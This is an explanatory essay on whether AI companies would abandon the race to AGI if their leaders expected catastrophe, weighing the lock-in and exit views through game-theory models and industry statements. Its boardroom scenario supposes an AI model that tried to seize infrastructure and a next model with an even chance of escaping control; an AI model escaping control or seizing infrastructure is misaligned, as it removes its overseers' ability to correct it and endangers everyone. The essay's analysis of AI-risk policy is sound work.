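# Would AI companies abandon the race to AGI if their leaders expected catastrophe?

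## The two positions and what each predicts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it. People often call them frontier labs because their models are among the most capable in the world. In 2023 the heads of those three companies signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies have kept building more capable models since.

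Observers disagree about whether an AI company would stop if its leaders expected catastrophe. On the lock-in view, competition keeps the labs going whatever their leaders believe about the danger. On the exit view, a lab would stop on its own if its leaders thought the danger was great enough, even if its rivals continued.

Lucie Philippon (2024) states the exit view unusually precisely in *The board of Alphabet would stop DeepMind to save the world*, a short research log on the forum LessWrong. Philippon wrote it during a training programme for AI safety researchers, called it unfinished, and professed little confidence in it. The log claims that if every decision maker at a lab thought the company was in a suicide race, and that its next development would bring "with near certainty the destruction of humanity", they would leave the race "no matter the actions of other actors". That is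 a demanding condition, since everyone who decides must be nearly certain. The prediction is bold because it makes no exception for cases where a rival is about to build the same thing.

Philippon was arguing against a view that people working on AI safety seemed to treat as fact. On this view, the labs know the race is suicidal but continue anyway, because economic and personal incentives determine what their leaders do. They will carry on until AGI arrives or a large outside force changes those incentives. The remedy therefore has to come from outside, through regulation imposed by an international coalition or, more desperately, through a "pivotal act", a drastic one-off intervention that keeps anyone from building dangerous AI.

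### The boardroom scenario

The log supports its claim with an imagined meeting. An AI model has already tried and failed to seize key infrastructure, so nobody doubts that a catastrophe is possible. Google DeepMind is preparing a training run that its staff expect to produce AGI. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, calls together the board of Alphabet, its parent company. He convinces every member that OpenAI is about to start its own AGI run and will win if DeepMind holds back, that other labs are close behind, and that the winner still stands to take everything. He also convinces them that DeepMind barely controls its deployed model, that its engineers put the chance of the next one escaping at 50%, and that its threat analysts see a 50% chance of human extinction within five years if it does.

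Multiplying the two estimates gives a 25% chance of extinction. There is another 25% chance that the model escapes and causes a large-scale catastrophe before people shut it down. In the remaining 50%, Alphabet wins and becomes the most powerful company in history.

The board can accept those odds or drop out. Dropping out means putting all of DeepMind's resources into alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intend) and control (limiting the harm when it does not). The company would start the training run only once it was confident of avoiding a catastrophe, even if OpenAI reached AGI first. Philippon expects the board to drop out because going on would be so likely to kill everyone, including the directors.

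A 25% chance of extinction is far from near certainty, so the scenario tests a much stronger claim than the log's original one. It tests whether directors would give up an even chance of the largest prize in business to avoid a one-in-four chance of killing everybody. One can accept the original claim and doubt this one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives a reason for doubt, suggesting that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. That is a forecast, and it concerns governments rather than company boards. But the post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) reports that two company leaders, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, have both put the probability of disaster at 10% or more, and neither has left the field.

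The same post helps explain why the words "no matter the actions of other actors" depend so heavily on near certainty. In its basic model, refusing to build is the best choice regardless of what the rival does only if the probability of doom is exactly one. Doom is then certain if anyone builds, so a company loses nothing by abstaining. At any lower probability, a company that expects its rival to build does better by racing. The author concedes that the threshold drops if a losing company's AI could also cause the disaster, by an amount that depends on how likely that is.

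In the log, Philippon considers three reasons why a board might proceed anyway. Some directors might think it would not be bad if an AGI killed everyone. Some might tolerate enough risk to accept the odds. Or the directors might break down under the strain and convince themselves that all will be well. Philippon thinks each reason is unlikely to apply and asks readers whether there are others.

A sane DeepMind director who cares about humanity and fears catastrophe might still vote to go ahead, contrary to the exit view, out of fear that OpenAI's model would be more dangerous than DeepMind's. Amodei gives a version of this argument for Anthropic's existence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that a company that built carefully and set an example could leave the overall risk lower than if it did not exist.

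Even so, Philippon expects real labs to be less likely than the imagined board to drop out before it is too late, because real boards would face much worse conditions. Their directors would not know what was happening inside other labs. Nothing would mark the moment when training the next model became dangerous, so labs would disagree about when it came, and a single overconfident lab could cause the catastrophe. A board might have to decide at short notice, and its engineers' warnings might never reach it. Some ways for the model to fail might be unknown to anyone, and the risk estimates would come from methods that nobody had been able to test on an unprecedented event.

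### Why a rival changes the decision

The scenario gives the odds if Alphabet stays in the race, but not if it leaves. OpenAI is about to train its own model, and if that model is as dangerous as DeepMind's, Alphabet's directors would still face a 25% chance of extinction after dropping out, and would have given up the prize as well. This is the strongest form of the lock-in view, in which stopping alone doesn't save a company's leaders if somebody else builds what they fear, even if nobody is greedy or deluded.

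Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, formalizes the argument as a model of two players deciding when to deploy AGI. The catastrophe harms both players equally, whoever causes it, so the loss cancels out when a player compares moving first with moving second. The remaining difference is the prize, which goes almost entirely to the first mover. Waiting normally protects an investor from a costly mistake, but here it doesn't protect a player from the rival's mistake. Tan calls the conditions under which rational players deploy despite expecting a net loss the "suicide region". In the model, this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, and Tan concludes that disasters short of extinction will not deter the racers.

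This result assumes that the danger is the same whoever goes first. If a second reckless project adds to the total risk, or if one company's withdrawal gives everyone more time, the losses no longer cancel, and a company has a selfish reason to hold back. If the rival is more careless, the argument for racing gets stronger. Much of the dispute is therefore about an empirical question, how much one more racer changes the chance of catastrophe.

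People inside the industry say similar things more plainly. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The letter, reprinted in full in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, went further and wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a consensus among AI developers that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

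These statements differ in strength. A company under pressure not to slow down could still slow down, but Gao's sentence rules that out. All of them describe companies whose leaders hold their current beliefs, and none addresses leaders who are nearly certain of extinction, the only case the log's claim covers. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, a commentator firmly opposed to AI safety campaigners, as writing that "we cannot get out of this arms race even if we wanted to". Yet even he makes an exception for people whose probability of doom is "well north of 50%". The two camps may therefore disagree less about this extreme case than their slogans suggest.

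### Three questions that people run together

Much of the argument goes astray because "would they stop?" can mean several things.

The first is the conditional claim that a lab's leaders would stop if they expected catastrophe. This is the view in the log and, in effect, Amodei's too. He calls halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks safe AI is possible, but adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Nobody can test that promise while he still believes safe AI is possible. Even if leaders wanted to stop, their company might not. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, a follow-up to the log, raises but does not settle the question of whether investors can force executives to build dangerous models against their own judgement.

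Whether leaders would come to expect catastrophe in time is a separate question. If they would not, their willingness to stop once they expected it matters little. The log's list of murky conditions bears on this question. Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, also warns in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that some players may have false beliefs about the effects of their actions, and that one who thinks the danger isn't real may rush ahead whatever others do. A disaster caused by such a lab would not be evidence of what leaders do when they expect catastrophe.

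A company's decision may also depend on whether its withdrawal alone would make the world safer. Carlsmith points out that the companies still in the race would continue to pose the risk that the departing company wanted to avoid. Anthropic similarly concluded in a 2026 report on the subject, according to a summary by Fudan University, that a pause by a single lab would accomplish much less than a coordinated one. Some campaigners for a pause disagree, arguing that rivals who imitate the leader would lose the research they copy, and that a leading company abandoning its own product would alarm governments more than any report could. Even if withdrawing did little to make the world safer, a company might still leave. Carlsmith lists other motives for doing so, including a refusal to be the one who destroys humanity even if somebody else is going to do it anyway, and the wish to follow the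 policy that one hopes everyone in the same position would follow.

Each answer calls for a different remedy. If leaders would stop but do not see the danger, the most useful work is getting them better information, which is what Philippon planned to study. If they would carry on even after seeing the danger, only outside force will stop them. If they would stop but doing so would have little effect, rivals need an agreement, however conscientious each of them is.

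### Exit, pause and pacing

A company "stops", or exits the race, when it quits building more capable models for as long as it thinks the danger lasts, even if its rivals continue. The exit can be temporary, as with the imagined Alphabet, which would resume training once it was confident in its safety measures. A company that has left the race can still sell its existing models and publish safety research, but it accepts falling behind. Carlsmith likewise distinguishes "dropping out of the race" from "burning a lead", in which a company that is ahead uses its lead to slow down and work on safety without losing its position.

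A pause is a weaker step, a temporary halt to some training or release that the company intends to resume. Companies used the word freely in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted the world to be able to "slow or temporarily pause" AI development. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that no single lab should decide the pace. OpenAI paused some training that summer after a security incident. A pause can do a company very little harm, and it is evidence of exit only if the company holds to it while competitors overtake it.

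Pacing, the term in the employees' letter, is an even weaker demand, since a company could meet it without leaving the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes pacing as companies taking adequate time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. He states that it does not mean halting training or technical progress.

### What would tell the positions apart

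The two positions differ most on how conduct should change as the danger appears to grow. For Tan, a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which players race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper about states, reaches nearly the opposite result, that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest once the cost of losing control exceeds the expected benefits of supremacy. The paper lends the exit view only partial support, because its moratorium is mutual and the log's claim is about stopping alone.

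The exit view also predicts that leaders will stop once their estimate of disaster passes some threshold, rather than slow down gradually as it rises. Below that threshold, worried leaders may race as hard as anyone, so a lab that presses on at a 10% or 25% estimate is consistent with both positions. So are short pauses that do little to set a company back, and halts that a government orders or that all the leading companies agree on. The cases that can distinguish the two positions are those in which leaders expect catastrophe, stopping would lose them their place in the race, and their rivals show no sign of stopping.

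| Conduct | Lock-in view predicts | Exit view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| As leaders see the danger rise | Training continues. Warnings and safety spending may grow, but the company protects its place in the race. | Training may continue for a long time, then stops once leaders think disaster nearly certain. |
| Costly stops by one company alone | None, or only brief ones that the company drops when the cost becomes clear. | Rare while leaders remain unsure; they occur when the belief is dire enough, even at the price of the lead. |
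| When rivals continue | The company keeps going, or soon resumes, and cites its rivals as the reason. | The company stays out for as long as it thinks the danger lasts, and lets rivals overtake it. |

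## What two-player games say about stopping alone

A company thinking of leaving the race has to guess what its rivals will do, and the right choice may depend on that guess. Game theorists study such decisions with tables that list what each player gets from every combination of choices. A choice is a best reply to a rival's move if no other choice would give the player more. It is a dominant strategy if it is a best reply to every move the rival might make. When both players choose best replies to each other, the result is an equilibrium, in which neither would gain by changing course alone.

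On the lock-in view, racing is at least the best reply to a rival that races. The exit view, taken as a claim about self-interest, requires stopping to be the best reply to a rival that keeps racing. This is much harder to show than that both companies would be better off if both stopped.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

People who call the AI race inescapable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from August 2026 whose author teaches philosophy, illustrates this game with two countries deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Building costs 1, and a country that builds them when its rival doesn't can take 2 from it. If both build, they reach a standoff and each has wasted 1. Building is dominant, meaning that it is better whatever the rival does, because it brings 1 instead of 0 against an unarmed rival and −1 instead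 of −2 against an armed one. Both countries therefore build and end at −1, although both would have stayed at 0 if neither had built.

In the post, the decision to use the weapons is a different game. Each country can retaliate if attacked, but a first strike would weaken the other side's retaliation. Striking a country that holds its fire now brings −2, which is worse than holding fire too. If the other side strikes, holding fire brings −5 and striking brings −4, so it is better to strike. This is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. It has two equilibria, one where both countries strike and one where both hold their fire, and both countries prefer the second.

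| What the two players do | Player's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma (building weapons) | Player's payoff in the stag hunt (using them) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Player goes ahead, rival holds back | 1 | −2 |
| Player holds back, rival goes ahead | −2 | −5 |
| Both go ahead | −1 | −4 |

In a stag hunt, neither side wants to break an agreement if it is confident that the other will keep it, so the hard part is verification. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side wants to cheat even on a partner it trusts. But in both games, a player does better by racing if its rival races. Showing that the AI race is a stag hunt therefore gives a company a reason to seek an agreement, but not yet a reason to stop without one.

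### Where the AI race changes from one game to the other

The post's model of the AI race has two equally matched players, who may be companies or states. If neither builds a superhuman AI, both get 0. If one builds it and keeps control, that player gets W and the other gets −W. The winner loses control with probability q, and then both players suffer a catastrophe worth −D. The model assumes that the first superhuman AI can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's AI matters.

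| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Company abstains** | 0 | −(1 − q)W − qD |
| **Company builds** | (1 − q)W − qD | −qD |

The entries are the company's average payoffs. When both build and the winner keeps control, the company is equally likely to get W or −W. These average to zero, so the company's average payoff when both build is just the expected loss from catastrophe.

If the rival abstains, building is worthwhile only when (1 − q)W is larger than qD, so q must be below W/(W + D). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this crossover is at 10%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when q is below the crossover and a stag hunt when q is above it. The crossover falls to 1% if a catastrophe is 99 times as bad, and rises to 50% if it is only as bad as winning is good. Hunter Ash's demand for a probability of doom well above 50% would be about right only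 in that last case.

The ratio of D to W is a value judgement, and readers of the post disputed it. One pointed out that somebody who expects the winner to shape the whole future could value winning more than avoiding a catastrophe. The same reader added that getting superhuman AI soon could decide whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. If W were twice D, the crossover would be at 67%.

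If the rival builds, the company gets −qD by building too and −(1 − q)W − qD by abstaining, so building is better by (1 − q)W. The catastrophe term cancels out, as it does in Tan's model. At q = 99%, with D nine times W, the company expects −8.91W if it races and −8.92W if it stops. The small difference comes from the one case in a hundred in which somebody wins. Stopping is weakly dominant only at q = 1, which the author calls a "knife edge". Weakly dominant means that stopping is never worse than building and is better if the rival abstains.

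A company whose leaders are 99% sure of catastrophe comes about as close as possible to meeting Philippon's condition, yet in this model its best choice is still to race if its rival is racing. The exit view therefore needs at least one further premise: that the company's own participation makes the catastrophe more likely, that its leaders think the rival might stop, or that they care about something besides winning, losing and the catastrophe itself.

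### How much one more racer adds to the danger

The following worked example is original. It extends the post's model, whose author did not make this calculation. Let p₁ be the chance of catastrophe if only the rival builds, and p₂ the chance if both race. A company that leaves can expect −p₁D − (1 − p₁)W. A company that stays can expect −p₂D. Leaving is better when

(p₂ − p₁)D > (1 − p₁)W.

The left side is the extra harm the company would cause by racing, and the right side is what it gives up by letting its rival win whenever the race ends safely. The table shows how large the added risk, p₂ − p₁, must be in percentage points before leaving becomes the better choice.

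| Chance of catastrophe if only the rival builds | Added risk needed if D = 2W | Added risk needed if D = 9W | Added risk needed if D = 99W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 points | 10 points | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 25 points | 5.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 99% | 0.5 points | 0.11 points | 0.01 points |

Dividing both sides of the condition by (1 − p₁)D shows that the company should leave if joining would remove more than a share W/D of the remaining chance of survival. With D = 9W, that share is one-ninth, whether the remaining chance is 90% or 1%. If the company already puts the risk of catastrophe at 99%, an increase of about a tenth of a percentage point is enough to justify leaving, but a second racer can add at most one point. A higher estimate of the danger therefore doesn't make leaving more attractive in this way. The decision depends on how much worse the company thinks its own participation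 makes the odds, and how much more it minds a catastrophe than it wants to win.

Added risk is zero when the first AI decides everything and is equally dangerous however many companies are racing. Some of the best-known models assume this. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the US research organization RAND, let two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that reaches AGI first gets A, the other gets B, and both pay a cost c if either accelerated. A country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival still gets there first with probability x, which is below one-half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

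(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger than that, the game is a coordination game with the same two equilibria as a stag hunt. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is one-quarter. Then the left side is 2, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma at c = 1 and could sustain restraint at c = 3. But if its rival accelerates, a country gains 2 by accelerating too, even if c is 1,000, because the rival's acceleration already imposes the full c on both. Abraham and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model and acknowledge that strategies would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. They also note that whoever comes second might profit from the leader's work. If B were larger than A, a country would do better not to accelerate even if its rival did.

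A second racer could add to the danger in several ways. In a 2023 article for Time, Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the risks of their field, compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person decides to sprint because Bob might sprint, and Bob would be less careful. Each extra runner makes it more likely that everyone falls in. Grace lists factors that could change the game, including how much a slower pace improves safety and how much the danger rises when more parties speed up. A company that leaves the race might, for instance, allow its rival to spend another year on testing.

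The loser's AI might also cause a catastrophe. Suppose that each company's AI has the same independent chance q of escaping control, and that the second one to arrive has a probability k of getting an opportunity to cause a catastrophe. A second builder then reduces the remaining chance of survival by a share kq. With D = 9W, stopping alone is the better reply once kq exceeds one-ninth. If the second AI always gets an opportunity, q must exceed 11%, and if it gets one half the time, q must exceed 22%. If it gets one only a tenth of the time, stopping alone is never the better reply. These figures quantify the concession that the post's author makes about a losing company's AI.

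The appeal of racing therefore depends heavily on whether the first powerful AI could suppress all the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that it could. They argue that domination may require being far ahead of competitors, and that a large lead would be hard to keep because rivals could steal the leader's model or learn from its outputs. If they are right, racing is less attractive because the prize for coming first is smaller and later AIs remain a danger.

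The risk a company adds by staying in the race can also be negative. Suppose the company's AI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe and its rival's a 50% risk, and each is equally likely to win. The overall risk is 50% if the company leaves and 35% if it stays, so staying lowers the risk by 15 points. Competition would have to raise both companies' risks by about 22 points before leaving became the better choice for the company. Amodei's argument for Anthropic's existence rests on this kind of calculation. The argument depends on the company's judgement that it is more careful than its rivals, and any competitor can judge itself the same way.

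### A pause that can still win

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* appears at first to support the exit view. In its model, each of two states can race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which makes its own AI safe but slower. An appendix derives a formula for when a state should pause even though its rival races. If the states are evenly matched in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, that threshold is reached when a catastrophe is about nine times as bad as a safe win is good. In the August post's model, at the same 15% risk, no value of D would be high enough to justify pausing alone.

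The difference arises because the pausing state can still win. On the same assumptions, it has an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins there is no catastrophe. Its pause lowers the total danger from 15% to a little over 12%, so in the model, racing instead of pausing adds almost three points of risk. A company that has left the race has no chance of winning, and setting that chance to zero in the model removes the case for pausing alone, however terrible the catastrophe.

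In the model, a frontrunner has more reason to pause alone. If it would win an all-out race nine times in ten, it should pause even while a laggard races, once a catastrophe is about as bad as a win is good, because it would still win about two times in three after pausing. The laggard would keep racing until a catastrophe was almost four times as bad as a win is good. This asymmetric situation is called "Subversion". The result offers some support for what Carlsmith calls burning a lead, but very little for dropping out of the race.

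### Motives that outlast the prize

A company facing a racing rival gains (1 − q)W by racing, which approaches zero as catastrophe becomes certain. If its leaders also care about something that doesn't shrink in the same way, that will eventually outweigh the gain from racing. In this case the probability of catastrophe does matter, and Philippon's emphasis on near certainty begins to make sense.

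*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes three games to show that the AI race need not be an arms race. In one, the arms race, a player uses up one unit to build weapons, and whoever has more weapons takes the other's ten units, so each player does better to build whatever the other does. In another, the "suicide race", everyone loses ten units if anybody builds, and the builder loses one more. A player therefore does better not to build, even if the rival does. Grace concludes that someone who expects near-certain death from powerful AI has no reason to race merely because others may build it.

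Her third game makes the catastrophe uncertain. If anyone builds, everything may be destroyed, and if it isn't, the players return to the arms race. At a 50% risk, building alone yields −1, both building yields −6, and abstaining against a builder yields −10, so each player wants to copy the other. Her payoffs imply that the game is a prisoner's dilemma below 45% and a stag hunt from there to 90%. Above 90%, abstaining is the best reply even to a builder, because the one unit lost by building exceeds the expected gain from competing. This holds even though a second builder adds no risk.

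Grace stresses that the numbers behind the 90% threshold are invented. The threshold is 90% because building is assumed to cost a tenth of the prize. If it cost a hundredth, the threshold would be 99%. The August post omits this cost, so in its model stopping becomes worthwhile only when catastrophe is certain. A realistic model would include some cost, so a self-interested company would stop at some level of danger short of certainty, though for a prize as large as AGI that level may be very high.

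If a company's exit makes AGI arrive later, the delay can matter more than the money, because everyone, including the people who made the decision, lives longer in the cases that end in catastrophe. Suppose that leaders think of the catastrophe as the loss of 40 years of life, value each year equally, and mind that loss nine times as much as they want to win. Suppose also that their exit delays AGI without making it safer. If they put the chance of catastrophe at 99%, a delay of about sixteen days would make leaving worthwhile. At 50%, they would need more than four years, and at 10%, the full 40. These figures ignore what people lose by waiting for a good outcome, including the chance that those now alive will die before the benefits arrive. But they show why somebody who is nearly certain of disaster might act very differently from somebody who thinks it as likely as not.

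One company's exit doesn't always delay AGI. A rival that is already ahead will finish on the same date with or without competition, and one that hires the departing company's staff may finish sooner. Where there is a delay, researchers could also use it to make the rival's AI safer, in which case the delay lowers p₁ and counts as added risk too. Models that let players choose when to move treat this more fully. Another motive Carlsmith lists, the refusal to be the one who destroys humanity, works like a building cost because it gives leaders a reason to stop that stays the same size however small the chance of winning safely becomes.

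### How certain is it that the rival will race?

So far the rival's choice has been treated as fixed, but a real company can only estimate it. When the danger is high, even a small chance that the rival will abstain is enough to make abstaining the better choice. Let r be the probability that the rival will abstain whatever the company does. In the August post's model, abstaining is better when r exceeds (1 − q)W/(qD). With D = 9W, a company that puts the danger at 25% should abstain if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will too. At 50% the threshold falls to one in nine, and at 99% to about one in 900.

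Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make this point about states in general terms. They call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, and argue that the worse mutual racing is compared with mutual restraint, the less confident a state needs to be that its rival will hold back. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. (The printed table, read with the row player's payoff first, swaps the last two, which contradicts the text.) With these numbers, a one-in-nine chance that the rival will hold back is again enough to justify restraint. They infer that inspectors verifying an agreement would not have to be perfect, and that even limited trust could keep states out of a race.

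Their argument starts from the racers' own assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, rivals have a motive to attack the project before it is finished, a loss of control would be as dangerous as any enemy, and whoever controlled a successful project could overpower their own government.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a player's restraint changes what its rival does. They say that racing persuades the other side that it must race too, while a player that holds back can offer cooperation or threaten to interfere with the rival's project. The post's model can include this effect if the rival is certain to race when the company races but may leave the race when the company leaves. At a 10% danger, the company then does better by leaving if there is more than an even chance that the rival will follow. At a 50% danger,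 the chance need only be more than one in ten.

The payoff tables in *Against racing to AGI* are weaker than this argument. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. The paper then lowers the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because racing is so risky, and the lone racer's payoff to 3 because domination is so doubtful. It states that racing is no longer dominant. But racing is still never the worse choice, since a player gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if its rival races. The case for restraint rests on the hope of influencing the rival, so the paper takes no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, a situation it dismisses as unrealistic.

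This may be realistic enough for an AI company. Suppose the crossover is at 10%. A rival that puts the danger at 2% is playing a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever anyone else does. A company that puts the danger above 10% is playing a stag hunt, but its rival doesn't see the game that way. If the company understands its rival's beliefs, it cannot count on even one chance in 900 that the rival will stop, so its decision again depends on added risk, delay and its own conscience. The RAND report and the moratorium paper both acknowledge that their models leave out differing beliefs.

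### Lessons about states applied to companies

Most of this literature is about governments. The RAND report, *The Manhattan Trap* and the moratorium paper all model states, and *Against racing to AGI* is mainly about them, although it mentions companies. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is also about states. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that they end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Only the August post and Grace's essays apply their reasoning to companies as well, and none of them studies a company's finances or decision makers.

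The most important difference is what losing means. Katzke and Futerman assume that states put survival first, and so count being at an enemy's mercy as no better than human extinction. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. The United States builds, because a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as extinction whether or not China kept control of it. If its rival is certain to race, a state with these priorities gains nothing by staying out, however much risk its own entry adds, because staying out always leads to the worst outcome.

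Company leaders have less reason to think so. If a competitor wins safely, they lose money and standing but stay alive and may well benefit from the technology. Suppose losing were just as good for them as nobody building AGI, while winning were still worth W. At a 50% danger with D = 9W, the added risk needed to justify leaving would drop from 5.6 percentage points to 2.6. Grace observes in Time that it may not matter much to most people if Meta beats Microsoft, though investors and researchers chasing fame and fortune might care far more. The difference would shrink for executives who believe that their exit would give a hostile state control of the future.

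A company has several rivals, however, and an agreement with one does not stop the rest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* predicts that adding players to its model would reduce the range of conditions in which a moratorium is rational.

None of these games shows that the companies are racing because it is in their interest. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The cities' hurry is not evidence that the horses hold treasure. Company leaders may likewise be racing because they have misjudged the odds.

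## Models in which companies choose speed, safety and timing

A company in the race can choose how much to spend on safety, when to deploy a finished model, and whether to stop if the danger grows. Researchers who model these choices disagree about whether a growing danger would make companies stop, mostly because they make different assumptions about what happens after one company holds back.

### Trading safety for speed

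*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind whose AI works, to 1, where another team's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

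Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Cutting safety slightly improves a team's chance of winning but adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams, these effects balance when each team chooses a safety level of µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, every team chooses full safety. The table applies the paper's formulas with µ = 1, which means that dropping all precautions makes up for the largest possible gap in capability.

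| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them both make disaster more likely. However, extra teams can reduce the danger when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Knowing about capabilities increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

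No team can leave this race. The closest alternative is to choose full safety, and a team that does so might still win. With two teams, e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, if only one team switches to full safety, it has a one in eight chance of winning. The switch lowers the risk of disaster from 50% to 44% but halves that team's expected payoff.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They also find that when the industry's resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and catastrophe becomes more likely. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm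 whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The article also reports a result closer to the exit view, that if one firm could convincingly commit to a slower, safer course, its rivals should slow down too.

An earlier model, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), leads to a different conclusion about the number of competitors. Polborn assumes that every firm ends up with a product in use, so the most reckless firm determines the danger for everyone. A firm that is more cautious than that gives up some of its chance of winning without making anybody safer. All firms therefore end up equally reckless, at a level that depends on the firm that values winning most.

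In this model, the risk of catastrophe is highest with two competitors, provided that none of them values winning more than avoiding a catastrophe. With more competitors, a small loosening of restrictions is less likely to decide who wins. Polborn gives an example in which firms value winning only a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. If a firm with 10% stronger technology would beat a single rival 57% of the time, the least dangerous equilibrium has a 7% risk of catastrophe with two firms and a 4.5% risk with five. If the stronger firm would win 95% of the time, the risks are 42% and 32%. Firms can therefore accept large risks for a fairly small prize when a slight technological advantage is very likely to decide who wins.

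### Why the size of a shared catastrophe drops out

The suicide region rests on the same reasoning as Dziuda's remark that a catastrophe affects a firm anyway. Tan derives the region from a model of pre-emption, or acting first to keep a rival from doing so.

In a simple model, two firms could each deploy an AGI now, at a cost of I. With probability q the AGI causes a catastrophe and each firm loses D. Otherwise the firm that deployed first (the leader) gets a prize V, and the other (the follower) gets nothing. The leader's expected payoff is (1 − q)V − qD − I, and the follower's is −qD. Tan also allows the follower a share of the prize.

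A firm deploys if it would rather lead than follow. Since −qD is in both payoffs, that happens when

V > I/(1 − q).

This threshold contains the probability of catastrophe but not its size. To find out whether deployment is worth anything in itself, Tan compares the leader's payoff with zero. There is nothing to cancel D in that comparison, and the firm breaks even only when

V > (I + qD)/(1 − q).

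In the suicide region, which lies between the two thresholds, firms deploy at an expected loss. The table shows both thresholds as multiples of the cost of deploying.

| Chance of catastrophe | Loss from catastrophe | Prize above which a firm deploys | Prize needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 50% | 100 | 2 | 102 |
| 99% | 10 | 100 | 1,090 |
| 99% | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

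Making the catastrophe ten times worse raises the break-even prize but doesn't change the other threshold, so the region between them widens. (Tan's printed proposition subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, which would make the region shrink.) Firms still deploy in exactly the same circumstances as before, but more of those deployments aren't worth the risk.

### What the cancellation depends on

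The follower's payoff assumes that if one firm holds back, the other deploys. Tan defends this by treating the race as already under way, with acceleration as the rival's default. The equations extend easily to a less certain rival, although Tan does not work out this case. Let a be the probability that nobody deploys if the firm holds back. The firm then deploys only when

V > (I + aqD)/(1 − q).

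The size of the catastrophe matters again once a firm's restraint has some chance of preventing it. At a 50% risk and a loss of 100, even a 10% chance that the rival will also hold back raises the threshold from 2 to 12. If the loss is 1,000, the threshold rises to 102.

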